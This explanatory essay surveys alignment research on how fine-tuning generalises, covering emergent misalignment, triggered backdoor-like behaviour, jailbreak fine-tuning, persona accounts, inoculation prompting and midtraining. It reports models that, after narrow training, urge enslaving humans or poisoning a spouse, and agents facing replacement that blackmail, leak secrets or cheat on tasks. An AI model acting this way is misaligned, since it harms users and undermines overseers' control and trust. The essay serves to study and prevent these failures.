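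The mathematics establishes this for Bayesian learners with large amounts of data, under certain technical conditions and if smaller terms in the formula cancel out. It doesn't establish that human values are much more complex than the available shortcuts, or that gradient descent makes the same choice. The paper presents the claim about gradient descent as a hypothesis, citing a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues in support. They trained transformers on simple prediction problems, and the networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that memorised. So gradient descent can move from simple to complex solutions, as the formula suggests. But the simpler solution was the one most people would want, and the networks that "grokked" arithmetic moved in the opposite direction, from memorising to learning the rule.

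Carlsmith's point about pointers applies here too, because a pretrained model that already represents the intended values may need very little extra complexity to adopt them. If adopting them added a complexity of 1 instead of 100, the shortcut in the example would lose its advantage after about 117,000 examples. Researchers could test the two views by fine-tuning copies of a model on increasing numbers of the deciding cases and recording when the shortcut disappears. If pointing to the intended values adds little complexity, a few such cases should correct the model's behaviour even in rare situations they did not cover. If representing those values adds a lot of complexity, the shortcut should persist until the deciding cases are numerous.

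## From 2025: fine-tuned language models that learn more than they are shown

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, found that training a language model on a few thousand examples about one subject could change how it behaved on subjects the examples didn't cover. They discovered this by accident while studying how well models can describe themselves.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code and their answers. One request, for example, was for a function that copies a file. Each answer contained a flaw that hackers could exploit, and nothing in the data mentioned the flaws.

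The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. When they wrote that they were fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and also found it in several open models and, at a lower rate, in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini showed it only when they asked for code.

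### The same code for a different reason

Gilbert + Tobin's *When finetuning can open a Pandora's box of AI risk*, a law firm's summary of the study, describes three controls. Betley and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on secure code. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with users openly asking for it for reasons such as a cybersecurity class. They "jailbroke" a third copy by training it on data in which 2% of the examples showed an assistant complying with harmful requests, which made it less likely to refuse them. All three gave harmful answers far less than 1% of the time.

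The control with the class matters most because that copy learned to produce exactly the same code. If learning to write insecure code were enough to make a model harmful in general, that copy should have become harmful too. Only the requests differed, which changed the likely motive for the answer. Giving a student a flawed function for a lesson is helpful, but slipping it to a beginner who plans to use it is careless or malicious.

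In another version, the data contained insecure code when the user's message began with a certain marker and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 50% of the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. So a model can confine bad behaviour to certain situations if its training examples show both bad behaviour in those situations and good behaviour in others. But the marker appeared only with questions about code in these examples, and the harm still spread to other subjects when the marker was present.

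### Why the general rule wins

The rules "write insecure code" and "be harmful whatever the subject" both fit the 6,000 examples. They call for different answers to someone who is bored or unhappily married, but the data contain no such questions. Adding more insecure code would not eliminate either rule.

A model normally learns the general rule, though most people would expect it to learn the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a survey of experts failed to predict this. They investigated whether a model could learn the narrow rule at all and, if so, why it normally doesn't.

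They used GPT-4o to write new sets of subtly bad advice on subjects such as medicine and extreme sports. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and every one became emergently misaligned. After 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model typically gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice on other subjects did not work well as a remedy, even though it fits the narrow rule and contradicts the general one. With one bad medical answer for every five good answers on other subjects, the model still became harmful in general. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The model therefore tended to learn the general rule even when some of the training data contradicted it, which suggests a strong inductive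 bias.

The researchers did produce a narrow model by penalising changes in its behaviour elsewhere. For questions on other subjects, they compared the original model's next-word probabilities with the fine-tuned model's, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Training then minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects,

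where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. The narrow rule was therefore in the hypothesis space, but training did not choose it without help.

They compared the two solutions in three ways. One was efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model. They multiplied each learned change by various factors and recorded the loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change, even when they scaled each solution to its own best size.

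They also measured stability by replacing the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is a random change at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, this keeps 0.8 of the learned change and adds 0.6 of the random one. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every level of noise. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the same medical advice, it drifted back to the general solution.

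Finally, they applied each change to the model and had it predict ordinary pretraining text. The general change altered these predictions more for its size, which suggests that pretraining had already made the distinction between harmful and harmless answers important.

Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity during harmless answers from its average activity during harmful ones. Adding this difference to a normal model's activity made its answers harmful, and removing the corresponding activity from a misaligned model made it behave well again. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice yielded very similar differences, and a difference extracted from one model could correct models trained on another kind of advice. Fine-tuning seems to adjust something the models already have, which takes less change than building a new rule about medicine.

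It is still odd that the general solution fits the medical examples better, since a perfect narrow rule would give the same medical answers. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical and sometimes fails. The loss on a word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a few very low probabilities can raise the average loss substantially. Suppose the general model always gives the right training word a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. If the narrow model gives it 0.7 in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.01 in the other five, its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.57. A reader doubted this explanation because language models are very good at identifying medical questions. The researchers had not tested it.

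Soligo and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they have not used them to predict the outcome of a new case. Their results show that the learner is biased towards the general solution, but do not explain why pretraining produces a model that needs such a small change to become generally harmful.

### How broad is general?

One critic objected that the misalignment is less broad than its name suggests. Betley and colleagues trained their model on code and asked it about life, but the 20% rate came from questions they had selected. On the larger set, the critic put the rate at 5.7% for the insecure-code model and 5.2% for the jailbroken one, which is nearly the same. The much higher rates in later work came from models trained on bad advice and then asked for advice on something else, so the training and the test were more alike. The researchers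 replied that recommending the wrong vitamin and recommending murder are very different, though both are advice. The objection is a good reason not to treat 40% as the rate at which harmful behaviour spreads from any narrow task, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice leads a model to recommend murder rather than only the wrong vitamins.

How researchers measure the spread also affects the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice and then tried to reverse it. About 40 examples of safe advice appeared to reverse the effect and protect the model against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent reversal disappeared, and they could make the model harmful again.

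Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced the single score with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test questions can explain the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave quite differently. For instance, one might be more deceptive and another more abusive, so "be harmful in general" loosely describes several different results. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much of the variety comes from the random seed.

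The spread follows a pattern, however. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) plotted how often models showed a behaviour on the training subject against how often they showed it elsewhere. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the points lay close to a single straight line, even for models of different families and sizes. Changing the length or speed of training mostly moved a model along this line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model learned it less well. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers of the network gave a flatter line, and models learned the task well but behaved unsafely less often elsewhere. These results count against Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that the results of training might be chaotic, at least for average rates of behaviour in models of this kind.

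### Old names for birds

This kind of spread can occur without harmful examples. In later work on "weird generalization", a model learned to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this case and emergent misalignment to support a general account of fine-tuning. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Pretraining therefore supplies a stock of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request. For example, people who use old bird names mostly lived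 long ago, and people who hide flaws in a beginner's code are more likely than others to wish people harm.

We can put this in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose a model's stock contains just three characters, with these starting weights and these chances of giving insecure code:

| Character | Starting weight | Gives insecure code unasked | Gives it when asked for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 10,000 | 5% | 100% |
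| Harmful in everything | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Harmful only in code | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Each piece of insecure code that nobody asked for multiplies the odds of both harmful characters against the helpful one by ten. After four examples, the helpful character has a weight of 1, the generally harmful character 100, and the character who is harmful only in code 1, so the generally harmful character dominates. Its 100 to 1 advantage over the character who is harmful only in code comes entirely from the starting weights, because both fit the examples equally well. On this account, that advantage reflects the pretraining text, in which people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind are rare. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, all three characters supply it, so the weights do not change and the helpful character still has the largest one.

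### For and against the stock of characters

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from the models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in emergently misaligned copies. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less harmful. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned, much as reward models inherit preferences from their base models.

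Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific version in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They suggest that a model has a default character that influences all the others, so the effects of training will spread most widely when it changes the default. A case at OpenAI had prompted the question. A model that was rewarded in training for metaphors about creatures while playing a nerdy character started mentioning goblins while playing other characters.

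The researchers made 120 fine-tuned models from two original models, training each to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or flattering users, under one of fifteen instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Before training, they measured how far each instruction moved the original model's internal activity from its default. The further an instruction moved this activity, the more the habit stayed confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

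They also reduced this distance by first training a model to respond to the instruction for a "playful" character as it would by default. They then taught it to flatter users under that instruction. Flattery was 26 percentage points more common under the training instruction than under others without the first step, but less than 6 points more common with it. For goblins, the gap fell only from about 62 points to 51, so closeness to the default does not fully explain the gap.

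*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a simpler explanation than *The Persona Selection Model*. It proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code damages the restraints that developers added after pretraining, so the model goes back to continuing text in whatever way seems likely. On this account, the model doesn't need to take on an evil character to produce nasty text, because the internet contains plenty of it.

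If that were the whole explanation, the fine-tuned model should also comply with harmful requests. But Betley and colleagues' model refused to give a napalm recipe, and it refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken model did. Rao and colleagues likewise found no strong effect on a standard test of such requests. A model trained on insecure code requested for a class also kept its restraints. These results favour the account based on characters, but the rival explanation remains possible because the insecure-code and jailbroken models gave harmful answers at similar rates on the larger set of questions.

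*The Persona Selection Model* has trouble explaining behaviour that fits no character. Language models have produced answers in which 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one produced a single reply in which 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, then incorrect, then correct. Marks and colleagues answer that the model is trying to portray a sensible assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but an account that can explain any odd behaviour as a poor performance is hard to refute. It is also easier to name a suitable character once the result is known. In another experiment, training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, made it give harmful answers, which few people would have predicted.

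The account may also become less accurate as training changes. In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, a reader described a scenario in which developers use more and more computing power for training with reward, and this distorts the assistant's character instead of replacing it with another that the model has already learned. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have goals that belong to none of its characters.

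### Giving the same examples a reason

If a model learns from what its examples imply, developers might change what it learns by changing the requests in those examples without changing the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues did this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained the model on examples with an added instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction when they used the model.

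Researchers first trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model trained on these without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time, but the one trained with the instruction added to the Spanish examples later used only French.

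The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on answers that cheated at tasks and on answers that expressed unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples removed most of the harmful answers to unrelated questions. The models still learned the narrow habit, and went on writing insecure code without the instruction. The instruction had to describe the bad behaviour, since a similar one that said only that users often ask for code had no such effect.

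Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Tan and colleagues explain it without reference to characters. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2, and training changes the weights a good deal to reduce it. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, so training changes the weights very little.

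This predicts that instructions which produce the behaviour more strongly before training should also prevent its spread better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four settings. But three instructions produced a lot of flattery and did little to prevent it, so surprise can't be the only factor.

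Inoculation makes the unwanted behaviour less common by default, but the model can still produce it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back harmful answers on other subjects, even though that sentence had not appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to do this if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted the effect less well.

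The training examples fit the rule "be harmful when told to be", but they also fit "be harmful when the prompt looks roughly like this", and they leave open how similar the prompt must be. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant in which the instruction contained an invented word for a quarantined environment, which the model had learned in an earlier stage of training. Putting the word in a prompt raised the rate of misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to 0.37. Prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered the behaviour too.

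## From 2026: training documents that steer what fine-tuning teaches

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns by attaching a reason to each example. Developers can also supply the reason before the model sees any examples. In midtraining, they continue training a base model on documents they choose, before fine-tuning it on conversations. Other language models usually write these documents, which resemble ordinary text such as memos, news reports and stories.

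Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. OpenAI has published one, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Li and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning often fails in new situations because examples of good behaviour fit several principles. If a model has already learned which principle the examples are meant to illustrate, the same examples might teach it that principle.

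### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

To test this, Li and colleagues prepared chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because the cheeses are affordable, because they are American, or for no reason that extends beyond cheese. They wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They midtrained two copies of a small Llama base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats.

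The first copy preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. The chats therefore strengthened the values, although they could not have determined which value each copy acquired.

Bayes' rule is one way to model how the two stages could work together. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters, and the documents about affordability multiply the weight of the matching character by 100. A character with no general taste makes each cheese choice with probability one half, and the other two always make it.

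| Character | Starting weight | After the documents | After ten cheese choices as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no general taste | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| Values affordability | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Favours American things | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The documents alone give the character who values affordability 9% of the weight, and the cheese choices raise that to 98%. Without the documents, the same choices would leave the affordability and America characters with equal weight.

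### An agent that is about to lose its job

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. A model handling a company's email discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends do not excuse harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, so the examples looked nothing like the test.

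| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. When the researchers varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, the combination did better than fine-tuning alone at every size. With Qwen2.5-32B, the combination achieved similar results with about one-fortieth of the fine-tuning data.

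With Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning on written reasoning caught up when there were enough examples, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. For this model, the documents seem to have reduced the number of examples needed rather than taught something that examples could not. The scores were too close to perfect to show whether a difference remained, and the researchers trained only one model at each size.

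They also tested whether a spec should explain its rules or just add more, by comparing a bare list of five rules with one version that added reasons and another that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Models trained on the bare list sometimes misused a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare list, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

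### Refusing, and saying why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, got similar results with Anthropic's own models. They began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines to do harm in situations much like those in their tests. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction that stressed transparency and opposed deception, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still declined in these new transcripts, but it discussed its values more often. Training on them cut the rate of harmful actions to about 3%.

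The AI takes the same action in both sets of transcripts, so the action can't explain the difference. A transcript in which the AI simply ignores the chance to do harm fits two rules, "decline because this would be wrong" and "decline in scenes that look like this". A transcript that includes a reason fits one of these rules better than the other.

The researchers got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This is better evidence that the model learned something general, because the assistant in these conversations never has to make the choice itself.

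Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with reward. They think this works because a model with gaps in its safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining to expect of AIs, partly from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

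### A charter for trading ships

In the experiments so far, none of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the documents. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few examples do. The models in the study act as dispatchers in an invented world of sea trade, choosing a crew for each voyage.

One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter excludes crews that lack the required skill or specialty, or that have already completed three voyages that week. Among the rest, it gives priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. It never mentions cost. Another set describes dispatchers who try to minimize costs.

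The researchers built the fine-tuning examples so that both motives led to the same choice. In one of them, the voyage has a difficulty of 4, so the charter requires a skill of at least 4. Adding up each crew's charges gives these prices:

| Crew | Skill | Price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is both the only qualified crew and the cheapest. If Kest charged 200 coins more, a dispatcher who followed the charter would still choose Kest, but one who cared only about cost would choose Uvara.

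After fine-tuning, Baines and colleagues tested the models on voyages where the motives lead to different crews. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights:

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents: follows the charter | Cost documents: picks the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 that fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 8,028 that fit both, and 164 that fit only the opposing motive | 13% | 46% |

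When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, midtraining determined which motive the model followed, as in the cheese experiment. Replacing 2% of the examples undid this effect. Smaller models showed the same sensitivity, and changing the examples generally mattered more than changing the amount of midtraining.

They call the effect of midtraining brittle, but the result is what we would expect from a learner that weighs evidence sensibly. The 8,028 ambiguous examples don't help to distinguish the two motives, so the other 164 are the only evidence, and they all favour cost. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake in one such case out of ten, and a cost-cutter picks it in nine. Each of these examples then multiplies the odds in favour of cost by nine, so seven of them outweigh starting odds of a million to one against it. A small share of informative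 levels corrected the CoinRun agents in much the same way.

On this reading, documents can fill a gap in the examples but cannot reliably correct mistakes in them. This is a serious limit because real feedback contains mistakes.

Developers also would not notice the change by talking to the model. The charter-trained model that had seen the 164 examples had largely stopped acting on the charter when choosing crews, but its answers in conversation showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as those of the model that had not seen the examples.

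### Rules nobody demonstrated

Developers hope documents will also teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven crew-selection rules out of the fine-tuning examples: the weekly limit and a tie-break that favours crews with more deferrals. Both rules appeared throughout the documents, and the fine-tuning examples now clearly followed the rest of the charter.

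All the models learned the five demonstrated rules, with or without the documents. On voyages that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions, so part of it came from the examples rather than the explanations.

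They found a similar problem with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". As fine-tuning went on, models used the rules shown in the examples more often, but used the rules missing from the examples less often. The researchers had not expected this decline. It might happen if a model treats a rule's absence from the examples as evidence against using it.

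The effect also depended on the training method. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter-trained version of another Gemma model was 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a version midtrained on unrelated text. When the researchers instead rewarded correct choices on the same kind of voyage, and the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. When a model did reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and used them to narrow the choice, but still picked the cheapest crew.

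The rewards fitted both motives equally well, so conflicting examples cannot explain this result. The bias towards cost must have come from the model and the training method. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the charter's rules or was ignoring them. They trained most versions only once and relied mainly on one invented task. They also acknowledge that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

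### When stories about good AIs make no difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a more negative result in March 2026. The researchers used a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

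On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the difference faded as the tests became less similar. In chat, the copy trained on bad behaviour was usually about as well behaved as the one trained on good behaviour, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When tested as agents, the three copies had similar average scores.

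If stories of bad behaviour help as much as stories of good behaviour, the model may be learning from their subject rather than their message. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn better behaviour in later training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AIs improved an agent's behaviour, which seems to contradict this result, but the two studies used different tests. Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail and similar acts, while OpenAI tested whether agents would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The closest thing to a shared test was a blackmail scenario among OpenAI's chat tests. There, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the other two, in line with Kutasov and colleagues' finding. The two companies' results still differ on how far the benefit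 extends, and only testing both sets of documents on the same model could settle that.

The results on training with reward also differ less than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of midtraining survived this training, but they rewarded harmless behaviour, which their documents also described. Baines and colleagues used rewards that were neutral between two motives, and OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. The effect of midtraining may last when later training supports it and fade when later training does not. However, the three studies used different models, so they do not test this directly.

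In another study, researchers midtrained a larger base model, with 120 billion weights, on documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution. These models blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, and the difference remained after fine-tuning and after further training on unrelated mathematics problems. They also did better at first when a user pressed them to change their answer or when two values conflicted, but this advantage disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether the same material would have worked equally well as fine-tuning data.

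The results are harder to reconcile for behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Documents about a constitution that does not discuss blackmail scenarios made blackmail much rarer, but documents that spelled out the charter's tie-break did not reliably teach models to use it. This is perhaps because pretrained models have already learned what blackmail is and that people condemn it. The documents may only have to connect the assistant to this knowledge, as in Carlsmith's argument about pointers, whereas nothing in pretraining makes the tie-break's preference for crews with more deferrals natural. If that is right, midtraining should work best for values that people often write about and worst for new or arbitrary rules. Nobody has yet compared the two under the same conditions.

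### Which stage sets a model's values

How much midtraining can achieve also depends on how later stages change a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning and then training on people's preferences. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on eleven subjects, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

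Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to express support. The datasets' creators mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts were a side effect.

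Preference training then changed the models' opinions little. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions, so they don't push a model towards different ones. Preference training did change the models' opinions when the researchers used a dataset they had made with a clear contrast. Different training methods also produced different opinions from the same comparisons, so even here the data alone did not determine the result.

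Other researchers found bigger changes at this stage in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released the data and a copy of the model from each stage. They ranked 265 values by the model's answers to almost 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. The ranking changed considerably during fine-tuning and again during preference training, but little during later training on problems with checkable answers. Fine-tuning made the model more cautious, and preference training made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

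These findings are compatible if Olmo's preferred answers were more compliant than its rejected ones, because Bhatia and colleagues also found an effect when the answers differed. The two groups also measured different things. A model's opinion on immigration is narrower than its ranking of 265 values, and the Olmo researchers found that much of the ranking reflected how readily a model refuses requests.

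Neither study shows that fine-tuning creates values from nothing. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, and the reward models built from Llama and Gemma already had preferences from pretraining. How much of a value survives also depends on the training that follows. Researchers midtrained a small Llama model on documents about compassion for animals. It scored 65% on a test of this compassion after fine-tuning on code, but only 36% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness.

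### Predicting the side effects of a value

Developers would like to know before training how teaching a model one value will affect its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict this from a model's internal activity. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They then tested each copy in situations where two values conflict.

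Their measure of the side effect compares how often a model acts on some other value before training, *a*, and afterwards, *a′*. If the rate rises, the score is

(*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

and if it falls, the score is

(*a′* − *a*) / *a*.

Suppose a model acts kindly in 60% of cases. If training on honesty raises this to 80%, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If kindness falls to 30%, the score is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5.

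To predict how training on one value would affect others, the researchers had the base model write answers supporting and opposing each value. One method averaged the model's internal activity for each group of answers and took the difference. If two values produced similar differences, training on one should also strengthen the other. The best methods based on internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05.

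So a value's meaning in words is a very poor guide to what else a model will learn with it. The internal measure is better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the shortfall arises because the method assumes that two values affect each other equally, when training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse. But Liu and colleagues calculate that a measure with this limitation could still reach 0.89. The method also assumes that the answers a model writes before training show how it will represent the value when it learns from quite different examples.

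The pattern of similarities was much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. This suggests that models from different developers relate values to one another in similar ways. If so, researchers may be able to study side effects in one model and apply what they learn to another. They still would not know from this whether people would want the shared pattern.

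### Testing on requirements the model has not met

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a mathematical theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples from the same source. In the paper's version, called Aligned-PAC learning, the learner also has to do well on new requirements.

A requirement has three parts: a way to score failures (ℓ), a source of cases (𝒟) and a limit on the average failure score (τ). For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in dangerous situations. Averaging everything into one score would let excellent routine driving make up for extra collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead try to minimise the chance that the system fails a randomly chosen requirement:

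P over (ℓ, 𝒟, τ) of [average of ℓ over cases from 𝒟 > τ].

They prove that a fairly small test can detect a system that fails too many requirements. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and we want to detect a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. Their formula gives 120 new requirements with 35 new cases each, or 4,200 cases. Each requirement drawn has more than a 5% chance of being one that the system badly fails, and 35 cases will reveal such a failure at least half the time. Each draw therefore has more than a 2.5% chance of exposing the system, so the chance that it passes all 120 is below 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%.

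This guarantee needs no assumption about the system's architecture or how it learned, which is a considerable advantage when nobody understands a network's inductive bias. It assumes that the developers stopped changing the system before the test, and that they drew the requirements at random from a collection that represents what people want. Passing the test provides no evidence about kinds of situations that the collection doesn't cover. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the choice of requirements as an open problem. They suggest that an AI system could help write the requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test.

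They also prove that a training method can satisfy every requirement in the training set. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model fails, trains another, and repeats. Each time the resulting system is used, it picks one of the trained models at random. The proof assumes that some possible model meets every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best weighted average. With 100 requirements, 95% confidence and an effective margin of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that about 24,000 rounds are enough. Fewer might be enough in practice, but nobody could train a large language model 24,000 times.

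Even then, the theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must see before it will satisfy new ones. The size of the hypothesis space is unlikely to explain this, since it could not explain even how large networks generalise to ordinary examples. A theory of learning from requirements would have to explain both why networks generalise to new cases and why meeting some human requirements should lead them to meet others.
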